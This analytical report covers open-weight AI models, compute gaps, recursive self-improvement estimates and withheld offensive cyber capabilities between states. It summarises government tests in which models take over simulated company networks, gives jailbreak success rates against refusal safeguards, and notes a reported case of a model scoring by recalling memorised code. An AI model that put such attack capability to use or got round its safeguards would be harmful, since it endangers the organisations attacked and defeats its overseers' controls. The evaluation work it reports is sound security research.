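Public weights equalise model quality, but not the number of copies each state can run. Suppose states A and B both download K3, and A can devote a million chips to inference and B a hundred thousand. Suppose also that sixteen chips can hold the weights and serve fifty copies at once. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* gave the tenfold ratio for American and Chinese AI infrastructure in 2025, but the absolute chip counts and the figure of fifty copies per sixteen chips are invented. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists K3's speed as 32.9 tokens a second.

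| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 |
| Inference chips | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Copies running at once | 3,125,000 | 312,500 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| Tokens per day | 8.9 trillion | 0.89 trillion |

The invented numbers cancel out when A and B are compared, and A gets ten times as much work from the same weights. B could buy the missing eight trillion tokens, but at Moonshot's list price of $15 per million output tokens, they would cost about $120 million a day, or $44 billion a year. B would also need a seller, and most spare chips may belong to owners in state A.

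Running ten times as many copies of a model does not always finish a job ten times sooner. If a share p of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in sequence, ten times the copies speed it up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/10). That factor is 5.3 when p is 90% and 1.8 when p is 50%. Searching a large body of code for flaws is close to fully parallel, unlike a research programme in which each experiment depends on the last, or a factory waiting for machine tools.

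Extra chips can also partly make up for a weaker model by running more attempts. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, and the best closed model did so in seven of ten. If K3's true success rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success, close to the 70% rate observed for single attempts by the closed model. But one success in ten is weak evidence for K3's rate, and the simulated network had no defenders to notice the nine failures. Repetition also doesn't help if a model has no chance of success, which may be the case for K3 on the hardest step in the browser test.

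The weights alone do not fully determine the quality of a model's answers. In *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, raising the reasoning effort increased both cost and score for every model with that setting. A state with more chips can use the higher setting more often.

An equal baseline can therefore give one state an edge over another, so the plain form of the claim fails at this step. Whether a tenfold edge of this kind can grow into dominance depends on how AI labour turns into output, which is the subject of RAND's model of two competing economies. The narrower form of the claim still holds, since K3 only made each state's existing chips more valuable.

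### Data, further training and skill

Users of a closed model have to send their data to its owner. According to the Atlantic Council, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues that besides paying for the model, buyers must reveal their knowledge to make it useful. With downloaded weights, a state can apply the model to health records, satellite images or military logs that it would never send to a foreign company. This helps every state, especially those with the most useful records.

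Anyone with the weights can also train them further. Moonshot did this with K3 to make K3.1 Pro, which has the same 2.8 trillion parameters and scored 3.5 points higher than K3 on *JFinBench*. A ministry with a copy of the weights should not expect the same gain for the same effort, because Moonshot knows K3 better than anyone else. Plenty of governments still try to improve public models this way. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift counts six national projects built wholly or partly on models from the French company Mistral, including Bulgaria's BgGPT and Poland's PLLuM.

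Skill in adoption is the hardest of these to measure. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that most corporate work does not need the smartest model, and quotes an investor who expects open models to eventually handle 95% of business queries. If that is right, much of the difference between two economies will come from how many of their organisations rebuild their work around an adequate model, and they cannot download the skill to do that.

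### How a private lead leaks

Public models stay only a short time behind the leading ones because the leaders' advantages keep spreading, partly through publication. Moonshot published a new way of passing information between a model's layers, which in its experiments needed 20% less training compute to match a standard design. American laboratories can use it as freely as anyone. This exchange favours whoever publishes least, as in Kokotajlo's account of projects that use public discoveries and keep their own secret.

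Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a follower copy abilities that the leader did not mean to give away. The follower needs paid access to the closed model but not its weights. Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and judges it closer to the frontier in post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour, than in the huge initial training run on text. One would expect this pattern if some of the refinement came from a better model's answers. The Decoder offers distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness in cyber, which would make sense if closed models refuse most cyber requests and so give followers few answers to copy.

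The industry disagrees about whether distillation is theft. Nearly 150 companies signed a letter that opposes new restrictions on open weights and calls distillation ordinary practice, according to the Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*. OpenAI signed it, although it had accused DeepSeek of breaching OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. Anthropic, which has made similar accusations, did not sign and wants a crackdown on distillation.

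Stealing a model's weights would give the thief the whole model at once. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) noted in 2024 that closed laboratories spend heavily to prevent this. A state that steals a model has no reason to share it, so theft would shorten only that state's lag. Even distillation raises the common baseline only if the developer who did it publishes the result.

A leader could stop much of the leakage by not selling its best model, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query. Anthropic did this when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The leader would lose income, which public models already put under pressure. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, calls public models the economic Achilles heel of the frontier laboratories, and he quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who considers open weights "inherently decelerationist". Leaders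 could also act together against distillation. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the American laboratories have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on this. It proposes granting the protection only to laboratories that publish capable open models on a regular schedule.

### Whether the releases will continue

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI at a conference in Shanghai. On 16 October his government proposed export controls on it in Announcement 48, which would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, interprets the draft as requiring an export licence for the weights of any frontier model that has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train,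 or ranks in the top ten of a leaderboard. K3 is well above the parameter threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* interprets that threshold as applying only to models trained on "important data", and the law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), calls the scope unsettled.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so nobody would have to recall K3, which would be impossible anyway. But a new model is not public until its developer releases it, so each release would depend on a promised "automatic licence" for open-source exports. Colville asks whether that will be extra paperwork or a new means of control. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the announcement immediately required companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand,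 which no earlier revision of the catalogue had done. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a proposal. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* saw them as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for openness.

Some companies have already become more careful. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their newest models before release. Releasing a reduced model still gives everyone a shared baseline, but a weaker one, and the developer or its government might keep a more capable version than the public one.

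Commercial motives may push the same way. ChinaTalk explains Chinese openness as the strategy of fast followers who gave up revenue to win trust and users. Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount product, and a company that can charge frontier prices has less to gain from giving its model away. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that officials in Washington were considering limits on American firms' access to Chinese open models. Under such limits, the two largest AI powers would no longer build on the same public models, even though the weights would remain online.

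Meta has moved in the other direction. It launched Muse Spark as a closed model in April, then later in 2026 published Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable open-weight model from the United States. The Indian Express reports that Muse Spark Open scored below K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, so the release did not advance the public frontier. But it does provide a second national source of strong public models. If Chinese releases stopped, public progress would fall back to roughly Muse Spark Open's level rather than end. American releases are voluntary and irregular, though, and Meta could keep its next model closed, as it did with Muse Spark.

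If every developer stopped publishing weights, public models' lag would grow by a month every month. By a rough estimate from Epoch AI's figures, the gap would grow from 8 points to 22 in one year, with the closed frontier rising by 14 points a year. For comparison, GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) are 24 points apart. Users could keep improving the last published weights, as Moonshot improved K3, which would slow the gap's growth by an amount that nobody has measured.

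## A laboratory whose models speed up its own research

Public models trail closed ones by four to six months. Leading developers now use their own models to write code and run experiments, and they can use each new model before anyone else. If better models make research faster, a lead of a few months could become a much larger lead in what the models can do.

Daniel Francis (2026), who runs a company that supplies AI to law enforcement, argued in Palladium Magazine that AI that drives research on its own successors gives an advantage that grows with time, whereas the advantages from atomic weapons and stealth technology soon eroded. The first country to reach that point, which he and others call recursive self-improvement (RSI), might therefore hold a permanent decisive advantage. For that to happen, the leader's research has to speed up, and the follower has to miss out on the same speed-up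 when it reaches the same level.

### A constant lag and a widening gap

Capability can be measured in months of ordinary progress, where one month of progress is what a laboratory achieves in a month without much help from its own models. If a leader and a follower are four calendar months apart and both improve at that pace, the follower is four months of progress behind.

Suppose that at a certain capability, models become good enough to make research three times faster. The leader reaches it first and makes twelve months of ordinary progress in the next four months. By then the follower, still working at the old pace, has just reached the capability at which the leader sped up. The gap has grown from four months of ordinary progress to twelve, but the follower is still four months behind in time, because the leader was at its present level four months ago. Both now work at triple speed,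 so the gap stays at twelve months of ordinary progress.

All the numbers in this example are invented, and other assumptions give very different results:

- **The speed-up grows with capability.** Say the pace is 3 at the starting point and rises by 0.25 for every further month of progress. If x is the leader's progress since then and t the time in months, dx/dt = 3 + x/4, which gives x = 12(e^(t/4) − 1). After four months the leader is about 21 months of progress ahead. After eight months it is 56 ahead.
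- **The speed-up fades.** Say the easy improvements run out after six months' worth of progress and research then returns to its ordinary pace. The leader's gap peaks at eight months. It falls back to four once the follower has picked the same easy improvements.
- **The follower has less compute.** It can run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, so say its own speed-up is only twofold. The gap keeps growing after the follower reaches the starting point, and so does the lag.
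- **The leader sells the model at once.** The follower can then use it for research too, and both speed up together. The gap never grows, and the lag shrinks.

| Case | Gap after 4 months | Gap after 8 months | Lag after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Threefold for both, at the same capability | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Growing speed-up | 21 | 56 | 4 |
| Fading speed-up | 8 | 4 | 4 |
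| Follower speeds up only twofold | 12 | 16 | 5.3 |
| Leader sells the model at once | 4 | 4 | 1.3 |

Gaps are in months of ordinary progress, and time runs from the moment the leader's research speeds up.

Having less compute slows a follower down because research takes many chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research compute on experiments and the rest on final training runs. A follower that downloads a strong model still needs chips for those experiments. If it worked at two thirds of the leader's speed for a year, its lag would double from four months to eight.

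The last case shows why the leader's unreleased models matter most. A model that anyone can buy or download speeds up research for everyone with the compute to use it. A leader gains on the rest only while it keeps the model to itself.

### What Anthropic's pace shows

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered events up to mid-July, the company wrote that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

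METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Mowshowitz quotes the central ones in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In the worked example, a twofold speed-up would turn a gap of four months of progress into eight. The threefold speed-up is at the top of METR's range.

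METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If that share is right, research would have run at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, and AI multiplied that pace by roughly 1.6. So METR's doubling and Anthropic's statement in August may be compatible even if we ignore their different dates, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past, while Anthropic compared research with and without AI.

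Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight because people had answered informal Slack polls without much thought, and because faster employees do not make the whole company equally faster. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its sample size and framing. It also warned that research could accelerate substantially before AI had fully automated it, a possibility the survey's analysis had left out. Anthropic also reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher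 gets done. But faster coding may not shorten the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

Much of the acceleration is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the internal models raised the estimate from 1.7, in the published safety report on Claude Haiku 5.5, to METR's 1.9. Measuring the lag between released models therefore misses the part of the lead that could matter most here.

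Model 2 also scored higher than its predecessors on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers, with 62.8% against 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mythos 5 scored lower than the older Mythos Preview, so small differences on the test mean little. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may be keeping Model 2 private because it is too specialised for customers, because it is too dangerous, or because releasing it might speed up other developers. If the last reason influenced Anthropic, the company is choosing to keep a research advantage.

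METR warned that the index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the years before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. But the estimate would be too low if automating more of the research speeds progress further.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to sell its shares to the public. Investors pay more for a company that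 is pulling ahead, so Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate, but a company with a real research advantage would also give McCandlish's explanation. Still, METR saw data that no other outsider has seen, and its public figure is fairly modest compared with what Anthropic's staff report.

### Claims from OpenAI, and what the models still get wrong

OpenAI has published less about the pace of its research. In September it announced that it had met its goal of an automated research intern, according to the Chinese writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"). Its next target is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. The September milestone is OpenAI's own claim, and OpenAI gave no figure for how much faster its research goes.

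On 17 November OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for AI self-improvement (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). It was the first model OpenAI had deployed outside the company at that level, though OpenAI's wording leaves open whether an internal model reached High earlier. Any developer that buys access can use Astra for its own research, but later than OpenAI could and on OpenAI's terms.

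*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, October 2026) found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research. But no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. The study also found no systematic reporting on how far laboratories have automated their research or how many improvements came from model-generated ideas.

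Judgement appears to be the hardest part of research to automate. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes an experiment in which AI agents, running mostly on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished conference paper. The original authors reviewed the results and scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both rejections. The agents ran hundreds of experiments without help, but they struggled to choose which hypothesis deserved the compute and kept pursuing dead ends. Two papers are a small sample, and the agents did not use the strongest internal models. Still, the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that models mostly assist researchers and contribute little on their own.

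A smaller company can get some of the same benefit without first building the best model in the world. In July the startup Weco had one AI agent rewrite another agent's code for eight days. According to Weco, the result beat a version that its human engineers had tuned for two years. Weco claims only the lowest of its three levels of recursive self-improvement, and the agent also produced some false speed-ups.

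### Whether the acceleration sustains itself

In the worked example, a leader can widen the gap just by improving faster, without an intelligence explosion. But the gap will keep growing only if each improvement makes the next one come faster. Cunningham and colleagues built an economic model of this feedback.

They start with algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. Better algorithms produce better models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if progress gets faster without any growth in staff or compute. The condition for this is:

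return to research × gain in research effort from more capable models × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast efficiency grows relative to the resources that go into improving it. Cunningham and colleagues put it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5 on the Epoch scale, meaning multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 index points. The middle term then has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so a model one point higher on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

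They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% a point, compounded, because engineers at Anthropic reported working four times as fast with Claude and the index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the gain per point is probably below 9%, but they also see ample evidence that it is rising. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

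The 15% threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and Cunningham and colleagues' survey of the evidence includes much higher and lower estimates of that rate. The table below puts some of these estimates into their formula, keeping their assumption that research resources triple each year. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
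|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Initial training, at frontier scale | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | All of development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9%, which would mean the loop already sustains itself. It is too early to conclude this, because research resources may also be growing faster than the formula assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research resources also grew tenfold a year, the return would be 1 again.

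METR's doubling does not show whether the loop reaches the threshold. Laboratories have kept adding staff and chips, so research could go twice as fast for a while even if the loop falls short. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in that assessment.

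### The dispute over returns to software research

The disagreement is clearest if AI does all the research. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of a laboratory's software lets it run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the return to research is above 1, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles efficiency again, and each round comes faster than the last. If the return is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and progress slows. Historical estimates of the return fall both above and below 1.

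Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could overcome diminishing returns. One objection is that automated researchers would have to wait for compute to run experiments. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so a laboratory could run more of them on the same chips.

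Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard it as a key uncertainty whether the gains shrink with each step, citing the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) on the sceptical side and a reply by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025). Economists have found diminishing returns in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of software, including Eth and Davidson's, also find that past progress was not enough to sustain its own acceleration. The two sides therefore agree about the past but disagree about what would change once AI supplied the extra researchers.

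Even a strong feedback loop could stall on whatever AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI speeds up. If the steps use equal amounts of compute and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the whole process still needs about half as much compute as before. Progress then speeds up briefly and stops, as in the case of the fading speed-up. A shortage of data, or of good judgement about what to try, could limit progress in a similar way.

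Better algorithms may also need larger training runs to be useful. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithmic progress has been much faster at large scales than at small ones. In an extreme version, capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute, so a leader could have better algorithms than its rivals and not yet benefit from them. But developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were increasing their compute anyway, and they might look for other kinds if it stopped growing.

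### What a wider gap is worth

If dominance depends on crossing a threshold, faster research helps the leader little when the time others need to catch up stays the same. The leader still has only four months to use its advantage, though its faster models may get more done in that time.

If dominance depends on how far ahead the leader is, the speed-up matters far more. For a four-month lag to be worth five years of ordinary progress, the leader would have to work at fifteen times the ordinary pace, compared with METR's estimate of about two. But if the speed-up grows as in the example, the gap would be close to five years only eight months after the leader's research began to speed up. Eth and Davidson therefore disagree with the sceptics largely about whether a short lead could be decisive in this way.

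Even a large gap may be confined to certain skills. AI research benefits from skills that are easy to test, such as optimising code. Cunningham and colleagues think that models could accelerate in these while improving more slowly at the less tidy tasks on which most of the economy depends. METR's doubling also concerns well-specified tasks. A leader could be years ahead in programming and mathematics but only months ahead in running a factory or planning a military campaign. How much a lead in programming and mathematics would help with disarming a rival is a separate question, though a lead in cyber skills might help a great deal.

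Keeping the gap open also depends on secrecy, since a rival that stole the leader's latest weights would catch up completely, whether it was four months of progress behind or twelve. Because a leader loses income by withholding its best models, Francis suggests that the American government could pay for the training runs, keep the full models for itself and its partners, and give the public weaker versions. This would remove the commercial pressure to release the best models.

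A follower might not know how far behind it is. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that laboratories would automate their research almost entirely out of public view. Rivals would then learn of a widening gap from a new product, a leak or an attack, and might overestimate it.

Speeding up its own research would not by itself give a leader the permanent advantage Francis describes. A follower with enough compute would get the same speed-up four months later, and the gap in capability would then stop growing unless the speed-up itself kept increasing. The four-month lag would lengthen only if the follower were short of something such as chips, or if the leader used its advantage to hold the follower back. Francis suggests a leader might hold others back with cyberattacks that disrupt other states' ability to train models.

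## Claude Mythos Preview and a withheld cyber lead

A leader that wanted to disrupt its rivals' training runs with cyberattacks, as Francis suggests, would need a model far better at breaking into computers than any its rivals could use in defence. In April 2026 Anthropic claimed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it kept the model off general sale. For some months, Anthropic therefore had a model with obvious military uses that nobody else could download.

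### Who received the model

Anthropic announced the restricted release on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $125 per million output tokens, about eight times Moonshot's list price for Kimi K3.

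Anthropic named no government among the recipients. It had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got early access to test it, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Anthropic offered nothing to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, which it listed as sources of state-sponsored attacks.

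All eleven partners are American, but people everywhere use their software. A fix to Windows or Linux protects a ministry in Beijing as much as one in Washington, provided the ministry installs the update. By using its lead to fix software, Anthropic gave up part of the advantage that a hostile holder would have kept.

Anthropic loosened the restriction over time. In October it moved the project's members into a vetting scheme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply to the scheme to use Anthropic's strongest models with fewer blocks.

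### What AISI measured

Anthropic wrote that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Outsiders could not check most of these claims at first, because Anthropic published details only of flaws that developers had already fixed.

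*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an independent check by AISI, reports results on small puzzles in which a model has to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

A real attack combines many such steps in sequence, so AISI also tests models on The Last Ones, the simulated company network it later used to test Kimi K3. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it reached step 22 on average.

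Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the attempt showed little about its skill with industrial machinery. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this newer version as the one Anthropic's partners had been using since April. The first published figures therefore understated the capability Anthropic already had.

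| Model | Availability | Completed The Last Ones | Average step reached (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On sale | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Withheld | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Withheld | 6 of 10 | not published |
| GPT-5.5 | On sale | 3 of 10 | not published |
| GLM-5.2 | Public weights | none reported | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Public weights | 1 of 10 | 17 |

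These tests were easier than a real attack on a well-defended target. The models started inside the network, nobody was watching for them, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once given network access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### How long the lead lasted

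The lead over other companies was short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement, and it matched the first Mythos version's three completions of the network. UK AISI and CAISI noted in their joint test of Kimi K3 that four publicly released closed models had completed the network by July. The stronger Mythos version stayed ahead for longer. Epoch AI's index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks put that version seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 three months ahead. People who saw little difference between the two models had often compared GPT-5.5 with the early Mythos version, or used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

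The lead over public models was longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gave public and closed models the same 70 tasks, with five attempts each, and looked for the closed model that best matched each public model's results. GLM-5.2, a public model released in June, performed like closed models from February, four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as a model from the previous November, nearly seven months earlier.

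AISI gave more weight to the four-month figure because it was based on many tasks, while AISI had only a few networks to test on. It probably underestimated the public models a little, since it made no special effort to get the most out of them. A more serious limit of the range is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before Mythos Preview. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether public models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

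A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller capability gap. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in expert working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a lag of four to seven months means the closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. In November 2025 AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, at which the older lag of six to ten months means tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. On those figures, the lag fell by about a third but the gap hardly changed. If the 4.7-month pace already held throughout 2025, the older gap was 2.4 to 4.4 times, so the gap did shrink. Neither calculation includes Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's longest tasks every time and so exceeded the range they can measure.

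The evidence conflicts on whether later public models repeated the April jump. Kimi K3's single completion came less than four months after Anthropic's announcement. But K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software, while the leading American models averaged 76%.

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, did better. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran the model on ExploitBench, it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. That suggests a lag of about four months. But Anthropic has an interest in showing that public models are dangerous, and a near-tie on one benchmark is weak evidence of equality elsewhere. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry), which uses Epoch AI's broader cyber index, places GLM-5.3 where the closed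 frontier stood six to seven months earlier, in January or February. That would mean no public model had yet matched Mythos Preview.

The security firm Irregular took a position between these two. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for a public model. Closed models began the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In a separate test of finding planted flaws, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs examined, so its scores may overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar software.

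Based on these results, Mythos Preview's lead over public models stayed useful for four months to more than six, with stricter tests of whether a public model had matched it giving longer estimates.

### Astra and selling a model without its attack skills

OpenAI faced the same choice in the summer and restricted some of its model's abilities instead of withholding the whole model. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level on its scale of cyber risk. OpenAI defines that level as the ability to find and build working attacks on many hardened, critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

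In September OpenAI released Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers, with safeguards that refuse dangerous cyber requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it sets tighter limits on accounts it judges risky. About one attempt in twelve still got through, but a customer who keeps trying risks being noticed and cut off, while OpenAI can use the model's full ability whenever it likes.

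On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* showed how large that withheld ability was. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that is much better protected than The Last Ones and has no deliberate weakness. AISI and the security company SpecterOps spent five months on it, and experts at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete way through, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI had expected no publicly released model to complete it in 2026.

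With its safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra took over the protected part of the network in all twelve attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all eleven that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

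AISI misconfigured a router, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended, though no passwords. Some Windows protections were off, the software updates dated from before September, and no security team was watching. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations unaided.

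Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on most skills but scored about the same on evading detection (52% against 51%), which is the skill an attacker most needs to stay inside a rival's network for months.

Haigh expects public models to reach the Zero Energy level during 2027, which would be between four and sixteen months after Astra's release.

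### What a holder could do in those months

Anthropic and its partners used the lead to repair flaws. A government with the same lead could instead have kept the thousands of unknown flaws secret, used them to enter rivals' networks, and left itself a way back in. Once the software's makers found and repaired the flaws, the repairs would have kept out new intruders but not removed those already inside. Access gained during a lead of a few months might therefore outlast the lead.

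AI makes this cheap to attempt on a large scale. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, ten thousand attempts on networks like Zero Energy would come to about $1.7 million. Real targets would be harder, and the attacker would still need a first foothold, which AISI's tests largely supplied. The attacker would also have to stay unnoticed for as long as the access was needed. Haigh says attacks by current models would be detectable, as long as defenders react in time. Many organisations do not, and he advises treating old, exposed systems that nobody can update or monitor as possibly compromised already.

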